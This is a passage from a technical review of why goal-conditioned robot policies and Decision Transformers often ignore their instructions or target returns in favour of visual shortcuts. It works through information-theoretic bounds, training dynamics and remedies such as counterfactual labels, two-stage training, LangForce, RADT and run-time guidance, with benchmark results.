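The five tasks in this diagnosis come from the Object suite, where π0.5 performed worst with moved objects. Across all ten tasks in each suite, its gripper first closed on the moved target in 22.0% of Object trials, 75.8% of Goal trials and 90.0% of Spatial trials. For OpenVLA-OFT, the rate was only 0.2% on Object but 85.4% on Spatial.

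Success also fell as targets moved farther from their old places. In another test on Goal scenes, with the old place left empty, π0.5 reached every target that had moved less than 20 centimeters, 55% of those that had moved 20 to 30 centimeters, and 24% of those that had moved farther. π0 reached 42.5% of the targets that had moved less than 20 centimeters and none of the others. These policies can use what they see to adjust a familiar reach to a nearby target, but they often fail to redirect it across the table.

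### Policies with broader training

Most of these failures come from policies that imitated recordings for a small set of simulated tasks, where objects were usually in the same places. These results do not show that goal inputs fail in general. None of the experiments tested a policy distilled from a planner that had solved each situation for many goals, as He and colleagues' planner did for the robot hand.

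Training on varied recordings can also improve a policy's behavior. Chen, Yang and colleagues trained their small policy on more than 10,000 hours of real robot data from 5,887 tasks, then fine-tuned it on ten tasks. One was to put a cup on a plate, with both at random positions. In eight trials, they moved the cup or plate while the robot was working, and the robot adjusted and finished the task every time. These trials test whether the policy follows a moved target, but not whether it follows a new instruction.

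The strongest counter-evidence comes from *π0.7*, in which Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger policy, with about 5 billion parameters, on data from many robots, including failed attempts, and on videos of people. Its input can include detailed instructions, ratings of how well the task should go, and subgoal images showing how the scene should look a few seconds later. They tested it on 14 sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms absent from training. It followed a high share of the instructions, well above π0.5 and its successor π0.6. But they caution that with so much training data, it is hard to know how new any instruction is.

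In two other tests, the instruction contradicts the recordings. When clearing a table, the robots in the data always put trash in the trash bin and dishes in a separate bin. In one test, the robot was told to do the reverse, and π0.7 did this far better than the earlier models.

In the other test, the robot had to move food from a microwave to a fridge, but all the recordings went from fridge to microwave. The written instruction alone did not reliably overcome what the policy had learned from the recordings, but subgoal images showing the next step did. A separate image model, pretrained on web data, generated each one from the instruction and the current camera view.

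## Why training leaves the goal input unused

In the microwave test, every recording went from fridge to microwave, so a policy could predict the robot's movements from the scene without the instruction. Such predictability is common in robot data, and it limits how much using the goal can help a policy during training. A short calculation shows this limit, but it is less clear why networks often miss even the gain that remains.

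### The entropy bound

The conditional mutual information I(A;G|S), introduced earlier, is the difference between the lowest prediction error possible without the goal and the lowest possible with it. Imitation training minimizes this error, so a goal input can reduce it by at most I(A;G|S).

Mutual information is symmetric: once the situation is known, the goal tells as much about the action as the action tells about the goal. Therefore

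I(A;G|S) = H(G|S) − H(G|S,A).

The last term cannot be negative, which gives

I(A;G|S) ≤ H(G|S).

If the situation almost gives the goal away, H(G|S) is small and knowing the goal can barely lower the loss. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, state the consequence for training, as they had in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025). Write L_goal and L_blind for the lowest losses with and without the goal. If H(G|S) is at most ε, then

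L_goal ≤ L_blind ≤ L_goal + ε.

The true gap can be much smaller than ε, because uncertainty between goals that call for the same action doesn't add to it. If J leads to ten equally likely depots, eight of them on the left, H(G|S) is 3.32 bits, but knowing the goal reduces the uncertainty about which way to turn by only 0.72 bits.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues argue that ε is small in most robot data because each recording pairs many camera images with a single instruction. They also assume that different tasks rarely look alike, giving the example of a visible drawer, which almost always means an instruction to open or close it. Both conditions are needed for ε to be small. Recordings in LIBERO's Goal suite also have one instruction each, but ten tasks share the scene, so H(G|S) starts at about 3.3 bits. Even in a shared scene, the uncertainty shrinks once the arm starts moving toward one object.

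### The loss at the junction

Suppose that 95% of the recorded visits to J have goal A and 5% have goal B. One decision in ten is at J, and everywhere else the right action is the same for both goals. At J,

H(G|S) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 = 0.286 bits.

The recorded turn determines the goal, so H(G|S,A) is zero and knowing the goal saves the full 0.286 bits. The average saving over all decisions is 0.029 bits.

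A goal-blind policy that takes the likelier turn always goes left at J. It is right in 99.5% of all decisions and wrong at J every time the end is B. The table shows how these numbers change with the mix of goals:

| Visits to J with goal A | Bits saved at J | Bits saved per decision | Goal-blind accuracy over all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 99% | 0.081 | 0.008 | 99.9% |
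| 95% | 0.286 | 0.029 | 99.5% |
| 80% | 0.722 | 0.072 | 98% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.1 | 95% |

Even with balanced goals, a policy that ignores them is right 95% of the time, because most decisions don't depend on the goal.

Balancing the goals is also not enough if something else in the scene identifies them. Suppose half the deliveries go to A, always by day, and half go to B, always at night. The light in the corridor then reveals the goal, so H(G|S) is zero and the policy can choose every turn correctly from the light alone.

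### The same data, different policies

The bound compares the best possible policies, so it does not determine which policy training will produce. If using the goal lowers the loss by even 0.029 bits, the policy with the lowest loss uses it. If using the goal does not lower the loss, policies that use it and policies that ignore it can have the same loss, and which one training produces depends on the network and how training proceeds. Lian and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they say that a model cannot learn to depend any further on its instructions if the bound is near zero.

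Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, tested the case where the goal saves nothing. They trained vision-language-action models on two LIBERO tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, so the image always identified the task. They then swapped the angles and recorded which task each model attempted. The table gives averages over three training runs, in percent:

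| Model | Attempted the task that matched the camera angle | Completed the instructed task |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 100 | 0 |
| MiniVLA | 100 | 0 |
| π0 | 99 | 0 |
| SmolVLA with an older vision-language model | 45 | 4 |
| SmolVLA without earlier robot training | 17 | 4 |
| SmolVLA | 0 | 10 |

All six trained on the same recordings, so the data alone did not determine the outcome. In an experiment, replacing only the vision-language model inside SmolVLA changed how often it took the shortcut. However, SmolVLA itself usually did neither task, so avoiding the shortcut did not show it could follow the instruction.

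A better vision-language model didn't necessarily help. The model with the highest average benchmark scores produced a policy that often took the shortcut. In a second simulator, where the background color identified the task, every model except the original SmolVLA took the shortcut in every trial.

### Cues that are easier to learn

Xu, Zhu and colleagues suggest that training favors the goal-blind policy because it is simpler. This is plausible at J, where "turn left here" requires only recognizing the place, while the correct rule combines the place with the goal. If depot A is to the right at another junction, the goal alone may not predict turns at all, in which case the network benefits from the goal only after learning to combine it with the place. But Xu, Zhu and colleagues' bound does not prove that gradient descent, which adjusts a network in small steps to lower its loss, favors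 the simpler rule.

The closest controlled evidence comes from image and data classification. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separated how well a cue predicts the answer from how easily a network can extract it. Its datasets had two cues, one correct 90% of the time and the other less reliable but much stronger in the input. When the less reliable cue was strong enough, networks relied on it more than on the better one. This bias grew with the number of layers and was small in linear models. In synthetic pictures of a circle and a square whose colors indicated the class, an image network favored the larger shape even when that shape's color was less reliable.

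Gerigk and colleagues found a similar effect on a physical robot. The robot had to place a cup on the left or right, and in training each cup color always went with the same side. When they reversed this pairing, SmolVLA with the older vision-language model followed the color in 17.5% of trials. They then trained it with a blue towel in the background of every left-side recording. The towel added no information, because the color already predicted the side perfectly, but the policy now followed the visual cues in every trial. There was only one training run per condition, but the result supports the idea that how easily a policy can extract a cue matters separately from how well the cue predicts the action.

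### Gradient starvation

A cue that a network learns quickly can also slow its learning of other cues. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this gradient starvation. In one of its experiments, a network trained on brightened pictures of dogs and darkened pictures of cats classified them by brightness alone.

The cause is that an example the network already gets right contributes little to further learning. With the loss used here, the pressure from one visit to J is proportional to the probability that the policy still gives to the wrong turn. Once a goal-blind policy turns left 95% of the time, this is 0.05 for a visit with goal A and 0.95 for one with goal B. The average pressure to treat the two goals differently is therefore

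0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095.

With balanced goals, the goal-blind policy turns each way half the time, and the same calculation gives 0.5, about five times as much.

At J, the training pressure to use the goal weakens but doesn't disappear, because the network can't predict the right turns from the place alone. It would disappear if every parcel for B had a red label that the camera could see. The network could then learn to turn right for red labels, and using the goal would correct no further errors.

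*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves a version of this effect for very wide networks with two classes and two linked features. In this setting, strengthening the stronger feature makes the trained network respond less to the weaker one. The paper also tests the explanation by replacing a standard penalty on the network's weights with one on the size of its outputs. In a small two-dimensional example, the network then used both features instead of one.

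Applying this theorem to goal inputs is still conjecture. It concerns classification with a cross-entropy loss, whereas π0 and many other robot policies learn continuous motions by minimizing squared error.

### A long wait before the goal matters

Networks can also be slow to use an input that would greatly reduce their loss. Sahasrabudhe (2026), in *Marginals Before Conditionals*, trained transformers on a task in which each question had K possible answers and an extra token identified the right one. The networks first learned to spread their predictions evenly over the K answers, which gives a loss of exactly log K. The loss stayed at that level for a long time before the networks learned, fairly abruptly, to use the token. With K = 2, this plateau is like J with balanced goals, where ignoring the goal adds 1 bit to the loss.

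Raising the learning rate sevenfold made the plateau up to 3.6 times as long, and smaller batches also lengthened it. Sahasrabudhe concludes that random noise in the training steps keeps the network near the solution that ignores the token. If so, an engineer who stops training too early could get a policy that ignores the goal, even with perfectly balanced data.

Rare goals may make this worse, although Sahasrabudhe's experiment does not test that. In the 95% example, only one decision in 200 is a visit to J with goal B, so a batch of 32 random decisions has about a 15% chance of containing one.

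Similar plateaus occur in other tasks. In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025), a network spent a long time predicting each symbol from only the previous one before it used the previous two. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) found that transformers stay on a plateau because they are slow to learn where to direct attention, but it did not establish why this takes so long.

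### A few goal tokens among hundreds

A transformer splits its input into tokens, and in robot policies most tokens usually come from images. *LA4VLA* also points to an imbalance over time, because the instruction stays the same throughout a task while the images and the robot's position keep changing.

Attention also makes tokens compete, because the attention weights each token assigns sum to one, so more attention to images leaves less for the goal. With 512 image tokens and 8 instruction tokens, all scored equally, the instruction gets 1.5% of the attention. For the instruction to get half, each of its tokens needs a score about 4.2 higher than an image token's, because there are 64 times as many image tokens and e^4.2 is roughly 64. A network can learn this difference, so the imbalance makes the goal harder to use early in training but does not prevent the network from learning to use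 it.

The number of tokens is only part of the explanation. The small policy of Chen, Yang and colleagues uses only 48 vectors per image, yet adding an information penalty to these vectors cut its success on LIBERO's Goal suite from 95.8% to 33.0%. The penalty also reduced how much the vectors changed with the instruction, from 49.7% to 13.6%.

Decision Transformer is a clearer counterexample. About a third of its input tokens are returns-to-go, yet they get little attention. Tanaka and colleagues suggest that the total attention is fixed and states and actions take up most of it. Another possible reason is that earlier steps often reveal how good the recorded policy was, so the return adds little information. The redesigned network mentioned earlier gives returns their own attention step and a second direct path. It reduced the average gap between achieved and target returns by 54.9% on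 simulated robots and 34.4% in Atari games. But the redesign changed several things at once, so this result does not show that competition for attention was the cause.

Gerigk and colleagues tested the role of attention more directly by penalizing attention from actions to images. The shortcut rate fell from 45% to 0% in SmolVLA with the older vision-language model, but remained at 68% in π0 and 79% in π0.5. By their measure, the penalty made language the main influence on every model's internal representation of the action, but this was not enough to make the π models follow the instruction.

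### Damage to the language model

Robot training may also damage a pretrained model's language ability. Many policies add a new network that produces actions, starts from random weights, and trains together with the pretrained model. Xu, Zhu and colleagues argue that the new network learns visual shortcuts first, and that its errors then disrupt the pretrained model.

The test was a simulated task of picking up a named object. With ordinary joint training, the policy succeeded 56% of the time with unfamiliar objects. Preventing the action network from changing the pretrained language model raised the success rate only to 58%. Training the action network on images alone first, then adding the instructions and training everything together, raised it to 84%.

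The last result shows that the starting point of the action network matters, but it is only indirect evidence about shortcuts. In the data for this task, the target was chosen at random from four objects, so the policy could not infer it from the scene. The gain may come mostly from a better understanding of unfamiliar instructions.

### The same problem in other models

Posterior collapse is a similar failure in variational autoencoders, which compress an example into a short code and train a decoder to rebuild the example from that code. A decoder that writes text one word at a time can often predict the next word well from the earlier ones, so it may learn to ignore the code. The earlier words correspond to the situation at J, and the code to the goal.

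An autoencoder's training objective, however, penalizes information in the code, so ignoring the code can be the best solution. Imitation training normally has no such penalty on the goal, so a policy that ignores the goal can at best match the loss of one that uses it.

Visual question answering models often make too little use of the image. A model may answer "yellow" to a question about the color of a banana, even if the banana in the image is green. The few words of the question affect the answer more than the whole image does, so an input with many tokens can still have little influence. As with an unused goal, the model relies on another input that makes the usual answer easy to predict.

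*Modality Competition* (2022) offers a tentative theory for networks that process several kinds of input separately and combine them late. In this theory, the inputs compete during training, and the combined network can perform worse than the best network trained on only one kind of input.

### When the training signal is a reward

The entropy bound applies to imitation. In reinforcement learning, a policy that ignores the goal loses an amount of reward that depends on what its wrong actions lead to.

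Suppose every trip has ten decisions, one of them at J, and a delivery earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the right depot and 0 otherwise. A policy that always turns left there makes one wrong decision in 200, but fails one delivery in 20. Imitation averages this mistake with the nine easy decisions of the same trip, while the reward for the whole trip is 0.

However, a robot learning by trial and error first has to discover the better turn. The recordings show the correct turn on every visit with goal B, whereas a robot that turns right only 1% of the time would deliver successfully to B on about one trip in 2,000. Training on reward therefore gives the robot a stronger incentive to use the goal but fewer examples of how to use it.

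Learning values for many goals from each step reduces this problem. It also makes the goal matter in the corridors, where the best action is the same for A and B but the remaining distance differs. Both benefits require the reward in a given situation to change with the goal. If each scene always comes with the same goal and reward, a policy can again succeed by recognizing the scene alone.

### More recordings of the same kind

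The entropy bound does not depend on the amount of data. If an engineer has recorded 950 visits to J with goal A and 50 with goal B, then records another 1,000 in the same proportions, the goal still saves 0.286 bits per visit. The extra examples may help a network that had too few to learn from, but they do not increase the benefit of using the goal.

More varied data doesn't help either if the mix of goals at J stays the same. Filming deliveries to A in new lighting may make the policy more robust, but the recorded turn at J is still to the left. Deliveries to B from another building balance the goals overall without changing the mix at J. Gerigk and colleagues argue that more robot data in general reduces shortcuts only when it adds the relevant variation. Here that means more visits to J with goal B, and adding 900 of them would raise the saving to a full bit.

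## Making a policy depend on its goal

The most direct way to make a policy use its goal is to add training examples in which the right action depends on the goal. An engineer can also keep the existing recordings and change the training objective, the network, or how the robot uses the trained policy. These changes often take less work, but they can't go beyond what the policy has learned or could learn from those recordings.

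### More goals in the same scene

Suppose an engineer has 950 recorded visits to J with goal A and 50 with goal B. The simplest fix is to count each visit with goal B 19 times. This balances the goals, so knowing the goal reduces the loss by a full bit per visit instead of 0.286. The weights increase the penalty for getting B wrong without changing which turn is correct. But the network still has only 50 distinct examples of B, and a mistake in any of them also counts 19 times.

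A few new demonstrations can do more. On a physical robot arm, Fang and colleagues gave π0.5 20 demonstrations of one usual task per scene and varied the number for four alternative tasks. Two were to pick up the left or right of three identical cups, and two were to put a cup on a plate or in a basket. With no demonstrations of the alternatives, the policy succeeded in 3 of 40 trials. One demonstration per alternative task raised this to 8, and two raised it to 22. Ten trials per task is a small sample, but the alternatives clearly didn't need as many demonstrations as the usual task.

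In another test, Lian and colleagues recorded 100 demonstrations for each of four vegetables in one scene. An ordinary policy trained on them moved the requested vegetable in 59% of trials, well above the rate of about 25% for a policy that ignored the goal and picked a vegetable at random.

### Counterfactual labels

A planner can supply the right action for goals that nobody recorded, but most robot recordings come without one. Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, replaced the planner with a pretrained vision-language model and a simple policy. For a wheeled robot, their method has four steps:

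1. A program cuts each recording where the robot's heading changes sharply and labels each piece with one of six commands, such as "turn left" or "go forward".
2. A small policy learns to carry out these commands without hitting anything.
3. At each cut, the vision-language model writes another instruction that the robot could have followed from there, along with the command that would begin it. If the robot turned right toward a hallway, the new instruction might be to go to a door on the left.
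4. The small policy produces eight steps of movement for that command, and the training data gains the new instruction and movement.

The small policy's output probably depends on its commands, because the program derived them from the movements. The final policy then trains on several instructions for the same image, each paired with a different movement.

Glossop and colleagues justify this with a lower bound on conditional mutual information. Let C be the command that matches an action. Since C comes from the action, it cannot contain more information about the goal than the action does, so

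I(A;G|S) ≥ H(C|S) − H(C|S,G).

If the data at J contain two equally common instructions, each paired with a different command, the first entropy is 1 bit and the second is 0, so the goal provides at least 1 bit of information about the action. This bound measures only how much the action depends on the goal, so it would still hold if the left and right labels were swapped.

The labels must therefore also be correct, and many were not. Eleven people judged a sample of 440 and found about 70% of the counterfactual labels accurate, compared with 60% of the labels for what the robot had actually done. The most common problem was how the movement related to the scene. For example, some new endings would probably have caused a collision.

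Even so, the counterfactual labels helped. On 27 instructions in an office, a kitchen and a park, the policy trained with them succeeded about twice as often as an otherwise identical policy trained without them, a gain of 27 percentage points. On a robot arm, the labels also doubled the success rate when the scene contained distracting objects. Without distractors, the two policies did about equally well, as one would expect when the policy can infer the task from the scene alone.

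Glossop and colleagues also tried using a vision-language model at run time to choose commands for the small policy to execute. This did poorly on every type of task, and in this case distillation improved on the slower process. The model could not predict what a command would lead to before the robot executed it, whereas the labels drew on complete recordings.

The main gap in the data is that the new endings have no images, so the policy never trains on what the robot would see after the alternative turn. When a person walked in front of the robot, success fell from 63% to 37% by day and to 43% at night, often because the robot avoided the person but did not return to its task. Glossop and colleagues suggest that the missing images or the robot's slow control rate may be responsible.

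### Rewarding actions that reveal the goal

For recordings that already exist, Lian and colleagues designed an objective around the ratio between a goal-conditioned and a goal-blind policy:

log₂ [π(a | s, g) / π(a | s)].

Suppose 95% of visits to J have goal A and the goal-conditioned policy always turns correctly. A left turn for A then scores log₂(1/0.95) = 0.07 bits, and a right turn for B scores log₂(1/0.05) = 4.32 bits. The average over visits is 0.286 bits, which is the conditional mutual information calculated earlier. The ratio is highest for the rare turns that the goal-blind policy would get wrong.

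By Bayes' rule, the same quantity measures how much easier it is to guess the goal after seeing the action:

log₂ p(g | s, a) − log₂ p(g | s).

LangForce adds 64 learned tokens, called action queries, to a vision-language model, and only their outputs reach the network that produces movements. Each token can draw only on tokens that come before it, so the policy is goal-blind when the queries come before the instruction and goal-conditioned when they come after it. Both branches learn to predict the recorded actions, but the goal-blind branch's errors do not update the shared vision-language model, which might otherwise learn the shortcut of predicting actions without using the instruction.

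A third term in the objective substitutes for the ratio. In the goal-blind branch, it rewards the model for predicting the instruction's words better from the images and queries together than from the images alone. This is a rough substitute, because the queries in that branch draw only on the images and so can't add any information about the instruction. The term may also help by giving the model practice with language during robot training. Lian and colleagues found that their ordinary policy lost the ability to converse coherently, while LangForce kept it.

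On four tasks in SimplerEnv, the simulator whose scenes look different from the training recordings, LangForce raised average success from 55.2% to 66.5%. Adding the action queries without the new objective raised it only to 57.5%, so most of the gain came from the objective. In the vegetable test, success rose from 59% to 81%. Training takes somewhat more computation, but after training the robot runs only the goal-conditioned branch.

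### Learning to move before learning the instruction

Xu, Zhu and colleagues use an approach that may seem backward, because it starts by training a goal-blind policy. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* splits the policy into two factors:

π(a | s, g) ∝ π_blind(a | s) × L(g | s, a).

The first factor is how plausible an action is in the scene, and the second, L, is how well it fits the goal. When the first factor strongly favors the wrong action, L must be very accurate to outweigh it. Suppose the goal is B, and at J the goal-blind policy turns left with probability 0.95 and right with probability 0.05. If L is 0.02 for left and 0.98 for right, the products are 0.019 and 0.049, so the robot turns right 72% of the time. If L is 0.1 for left and 0.9 for right, it turns right only 32% of the time.

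This is less of a problem when the first factor covers many possibilities. For grasping, the first factor is a pretrained model that proposes many possible grasps from the image. The second, trained afterwards with instructions, gives more weight to the grasps that fit the request.

*APT*, the follow-up by Xu, Zhu and colleagues, keeps the two stages but trains a single policy. In the first stage, the vision-language model stays frozen while half the layers of the action network learn from images and movements alone. In the second, the engineer inserts a new layer after each old one, adds the instructions and trains the whole policy. Learned gates control how much each layer of the vision-language model contributes. This order is meant to teach the action network to produce competent movements before its errors can affect the vision-language model.

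On a physical robot with unfamiliar objects, containers and surroundings, APT succeeded in 28 of 40 trials, compared with 16 for π0.5. When one long instruction described two tasks, APT still performed well, but π0.5 almost always failed, typically because it kept doing the first task. APT needs an extra stage of training, and it generalized much less well to new objects and surroundings when trained only on data for the final tasks.

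Xu, Zhu and colleagues also compared the methods on LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO that either moves objects or asks for a different object in a familiar scene. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over its four suites:

| Policy | Moved objects | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 21 | 1 |
| LangForce | 7 | 21 |
| APT | 27 | 28 |

LangForce followed new instructions much more often than π0.5 but did worse when objects were moved. Xu, Zhu and colleagues suggest that LangForce relied too heavily on the instruction and too little on visual input.

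Zhang and colleagues report results less favorable to APT. On three of the four suites, APT scored 18.8% with moved objects, compared with 31.7% for π0.5. With new instructions, the two were nearly equal, at 30.9% and 29.6%. The two groups' results for π0.5 with new instructions, 1% and 29.6%, differ too much to be explained by chance. The groups may have used different trained versions or test settings, so APT's advantage on this benchmark is uncertain.

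### Penalizing reversed requests

Yang and Zhang's minimum requirement for target returns is that a higher target never lead to worse behavior. Their method, Q-ALIGN DT, is a version of Decision Transformer that turns this requirement into a training penalty. During training, they shift the target up or down, see which action the policy would choose instead, and compare it with the original action using a learned value function Q.

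Suppose the policy chooses an action with an estimated value of 55 when the target is 60, and one with an estimated value of 50 when the target is 80. The penalty is 5 because raising the target lowered the value by 5. If the second action had a value of 56, there would be no penalty, even though the value would have risen by only 1 while the target rose by 20.

There would also be no penalty if the policy ignored the target, since both actions would then have the same value. The penalty therefore prevents reversed responses but does not by itself make the policy respond to the target. The policy has to learn that from the other part of the objective, which imitates recordings labeled with different returns. Adding a convolution layer that blends neighboring tokens before the attention step also helped. Removing it raised the average error on one group of datasets from 9.2 to 14.2.

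The value function also has to recognize good behavior that was rare in the recordings, so Yang and Zhang train it on the actions the policy would choose for targets higher than those recorded. Leaving out this step increased errors, especially at low targets.

Across nine datasets of simulated robots, the method's average root-mean-square error between achieved and target returns was 9.0, compared with 21.4 for the original Decision Transformer. It also had the highest total score when the target was set to the highest return. QT, the earlier method that used a value function, had improved scores but reduced control over the return.

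In HalfCheetah, most of the reward is for forward speed. Yang and Zhang converted requested speeds into target returns and tested policies that had trained only on returns. Q-ALIGN DT scored −142 at matching the requested speeds, and the next best return-conditioned policy scored −755 (closer to zero is better). Here, the old reward happened to measure almost the same thing as the new goal. If the reward were for deliveries to A, setting a target return would not work as a way to request deliveries to B.

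The method depends on an accurate value function. When rewards were rare, as in a maze with a reward only at the exit, training that function took extra preparation.

### A separate route for the target

Changing the network can also make a goal harder to ignore. The redesigned network mentioned earlier, the Return-Aligned Decision Transformer (RADT) of Tanaka and colleagues, keeps returns from competing with situations and actions for attention. Situations and actions first attend only to one another, and two further steps bring in the returns:

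- In the attention step, each situation or action attends only to the returns-to-go.
- In the scaling step, small networks use the current return-to-go to compute two numbers, γ and β, for each feature x of the situation or action. After normalizing x, the program replaces it with (1 + γ)x + β.

The error reductions given earlier, 54.9% on simulated robots and 34.4% in Atari games, come from the introduction to Tanaka and colleagues' paper. The results section gives 44.6% and 65.5%, which fit the paper's tables. The introduction's figures are close to the share of the error that remained, so that share was probably reported as the reduction by mistake.

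To find out which step mattered, Tanaka and colleagues removed each in turn. The table gives the remaining error on four robots, as a fraction of Decision Transformer's:

| Steps included | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Scaling only | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Attention only | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

On every robot, the scaling step reduced the error more than giving returns their own attention did. On Hopper, the separate attention removed only 7% of the error. Connecting the current target directly to the features that determine the action seems to matter more than increasing the attention it receives.

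RADT needs slightly more computation than Decision Transformer, and the data still limit what it can do. With HalfCheetah recordings from one half-trained policy, the average distance from the target barely changed, from 36.9 to 36.3. If the recordings contain little variation in how the robot runs, the policy has few behaviors to choose from, even when it is designed to follow its target more closely.

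### Amplifying the goal at run time

A finished policy may respond to its goal in the right direction, but too weakly. Fang and colleagues strengthen the response without retraining the policy. Their method, counterfactual action guidance, computes one action with the goal and one without it, then extends the difference:

a = a_blind + ω(a_goal − a_blind).

Setting ω = 1 gives the policy's ordinary action. Higher values move the action further in the direction the goal already shifts it.

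Suppose the robot at J outputs a heading in degrees, with positive numbers to the right, and any heading from 30 to 60 gets it into the right corridor. Without a goal, it outputs −40, which leads toward the left corridor. Goal B changes this only to −10, which would take the robot into the wall between the corridors. For goal C, another depot on the right, the policy already outputs a correct heading of 45.

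| ω | Heading for B | Heading for C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | 45 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 87.5 |
| 2.5 | 35 | 172.5 |
| 4 | 80 | 300 |

For goal B, ω = 2.5 works, 1.5 is too weak, and 4 makes the policy overshoot into the wall. For goal C, even ω = 1.5 turns a correct heading into a wrong one. The overshoot is worst when the policy already responds strongly to its goal, so the same ω can help with some goals and cause errors with others.

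Fang and colleagues also found that too much guidance made movements less accurate. They chose ω = 1.5 for π0 and π0.5, and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, which relied more on the scene. The goal-blind action can come from the same policy with a blank instruction or from a second policy trained without instructions. The table gives π0.5's results on LIBERO-CF, their test with unusual requests in familiar scenes, in percent:

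| Goal-blind action from | Touched the requested object | Completed the requested task | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 30.8 | 13.2 | 60.9 |
| Blank instruction | 40.5 | 16.8 | 43.5 |
| Separate policy | 46.3 | 21.7 | 36.2 |

Guidance reduced completion of the old task much more than it increased completion of the new one, so in many trials the robot completed neither. For OpenVLA-OFT, completion of the requested task rose only from 0.4% to 2.1%, even with a separate goal-blind policy. Instructions had little effect on this model before guidance was applied, so guidance had little to amplify.

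The tests with extra demonstrations also show that guidance cannot create a skill the policy lacks, a limit that Fang and colleagues note. Guidance raised success from 3 to 8 of 40 trials with no demonstrations of the alternative tasks, from 8 to 20 with one per task, and from 22 to 30 with two. With no demonstrations, the entire gain came from putting the cup on the plate, which the policy could already do sometimes. The other three tasks stayed at zero.

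Image generators often use similar guidance, and their developers usually prepare for it by removing the text from some training examples. When Fang and colleagues removed instructions from some robot training examples, π0.5's success in one suite fell from 24.4% to 3.7%, because the policy relied even more on the scene. Guidance also increased the time needed to compute a short sequence of movements from 80 to about 130 milliseconds, and using a separate goal-blind policy nearly doubled the memory required.

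### When the instruction points to the wrong place

Guidance relies on the goal pushing the action in the right direction. This fails for π0.5 when an object has moved, because the image route and the direct route then pull the arm toward different places.

Suppose the arm moves along a line, where positive velocities point toward the object and negative ones toward its old place. Without an instruction, the arm stays still. With one, the image route adds 1 and the direct route adds −3, so the arm moves at −2. Guidance with ω = 1.5 multiplies the instruction's total effect by 1.5, so the arm moves toward the old place faster, at −3. A higher ω makes this worse, because it amplifies the outdated association along with the useful information.

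Zhang and colleagues adjust the two effects separately. π0.5 produces a movement by starting from random noise and refining it in several small steps. At each step, their pathway-separated guidance computes the ordinary refinement v and two others. One prevents the main camera's image tokens from reading the names of objects, and v_g is the change this makes. The other prevents the action tokens from reading the instruction directly, and v_d is the change from that. The method then uses

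v + a·v_g − b·v_d,

with a = 5 and b = 1. In the example, this gives −2 + 5 × 1 − (−3) = 6, so the arm moves toward the object.

On LIBERO's Object tasks with moved objects, this raised success from 16.6% to 40.8%, while success on the original tasks fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%. Ordinary guidance left success with moved objects at 16.4% and reduced success on the original tasks to 87.7%. The alphabet soup trials show why ordinary guidance didn't help with moved objects. It cut the number of trials in which the gripper first closed on the soup from 21 to 5 of 50. In most of the other trials, the gripper closed on the butter, which was now in the soup's old position.

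Amplifying the whole instruction can work. RSS, which does this but also requires training, succeeded in 54.8% of the same trials, more than pathway-separated guidance. On LIBERO-CF, pathway-separated guidance helped π0.5 reach the requested object more often, but π0.5 completed about as many tasks as it did with ordinary guidance (18.2% versus 17.9%).

Zhang and colleagues' method also depends on the image route working, so it did not help with the barbecue sauce mentioned earlier. When targets were more than 30 centimeters from their old places, the method raised the arm's rate of reaching them from 24% to 50%, but task success rose only from 6% to 13%. The method requires access to the network's internals, and each refinement takes two extra runs of the action network. Zhang and colleagues also chose a and b using some of the starting positions from their final tests, so the results may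 be slightly optimistic.

### What no objective can recover

Some of these methods improve goal-following without any new recordings. However, no training objective can replace new recordings if the scene exactly determines the goal and there is no other source of information.

Suppose every recorded trip through J went to A, and two buildings look identical along the recorded routes. B is to the right of J in one building and up a staircase straight ahead in the other. The recordings are the same, so the same training procedure produces the same policy for both buildings. Whichever way that policy goes at J when the goal is B, it will be wrong in at least one of them.

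This argument holds for any training objective. An engineer can reward the policy for taking a different action when the goal is B, but the recordings do not determine what that action should be. In terms of Xu, Zhu and colleagues' two factors, if the goal-blind policy gives right turns zero probability, multiplying by L leaves that probability at zero.

LangForce improved instruction-following with existing recordings, but the necessary information was already available, and the method may have helped the policy use it. Its training data for SimplerEnv came from two large collections, in which an object that isn't part of the task in one scene can be the target in another. Its vision-language model had also learned what words such as "carrot" mean before any robot training.

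Counterfactual labels also add information from other data. Glossop and colleagues' vision-language model can recognize a door on the left because of its pretraining, and the small policy can turn left because it learned to in other recordings. π0.5 could sometimes put a cup on a plate without a demonstration in that scene, probably because of its earlier robot training. A delivery robot that had learned to follow signs at other junctions could find B from J if a sign showed the way.

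The argument also requires that the scene determine the goal exactly. If even 1% of visits to J have goal B, the recordings contain the correct turn, and a better objective or more weight on those visits can help the network learn it. Lian and colleagues say the fundamental long-term solution is to collect scenes with several possible tasks. They expect objectives like theirs to remain useful because a policy can still find shortcuts in varied data.

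### From symptom to remedy

The right remedy depends on how the policy fails when only its goal changes, and on what its training data contain:

| Symptom | First thing to try | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Does the old task for every goal, and each training scene had one goal | Record other goals in the same scenes, query a planner, or add counterfactual labels | Generated labels may be wrong |
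| Does the old task, although the scenes include a few examples of other goals | Give those examples more weight, then try LangForce's objective | May respond less well to moved objects |
| Follows familiar instructions but not requests for new objects | Two-stage training | Needs large and varied robot data |
| Achieves about the same return for every target | A direct connection from the target to the action, as in RADT | Recorded returns must vary |
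| Does worse when asked for a higher return | Q-ALIGN DT's penalty | Needs an accurate value function |
| Shifts toward the new goal but not far enough | Counterfactual action guidance | Can overshoot on goals it already follows |
| Reaches for the requested object's old place | Move objects between training recordings, or use pathway-separated guidance | Guidance only works if the network can locate the object |
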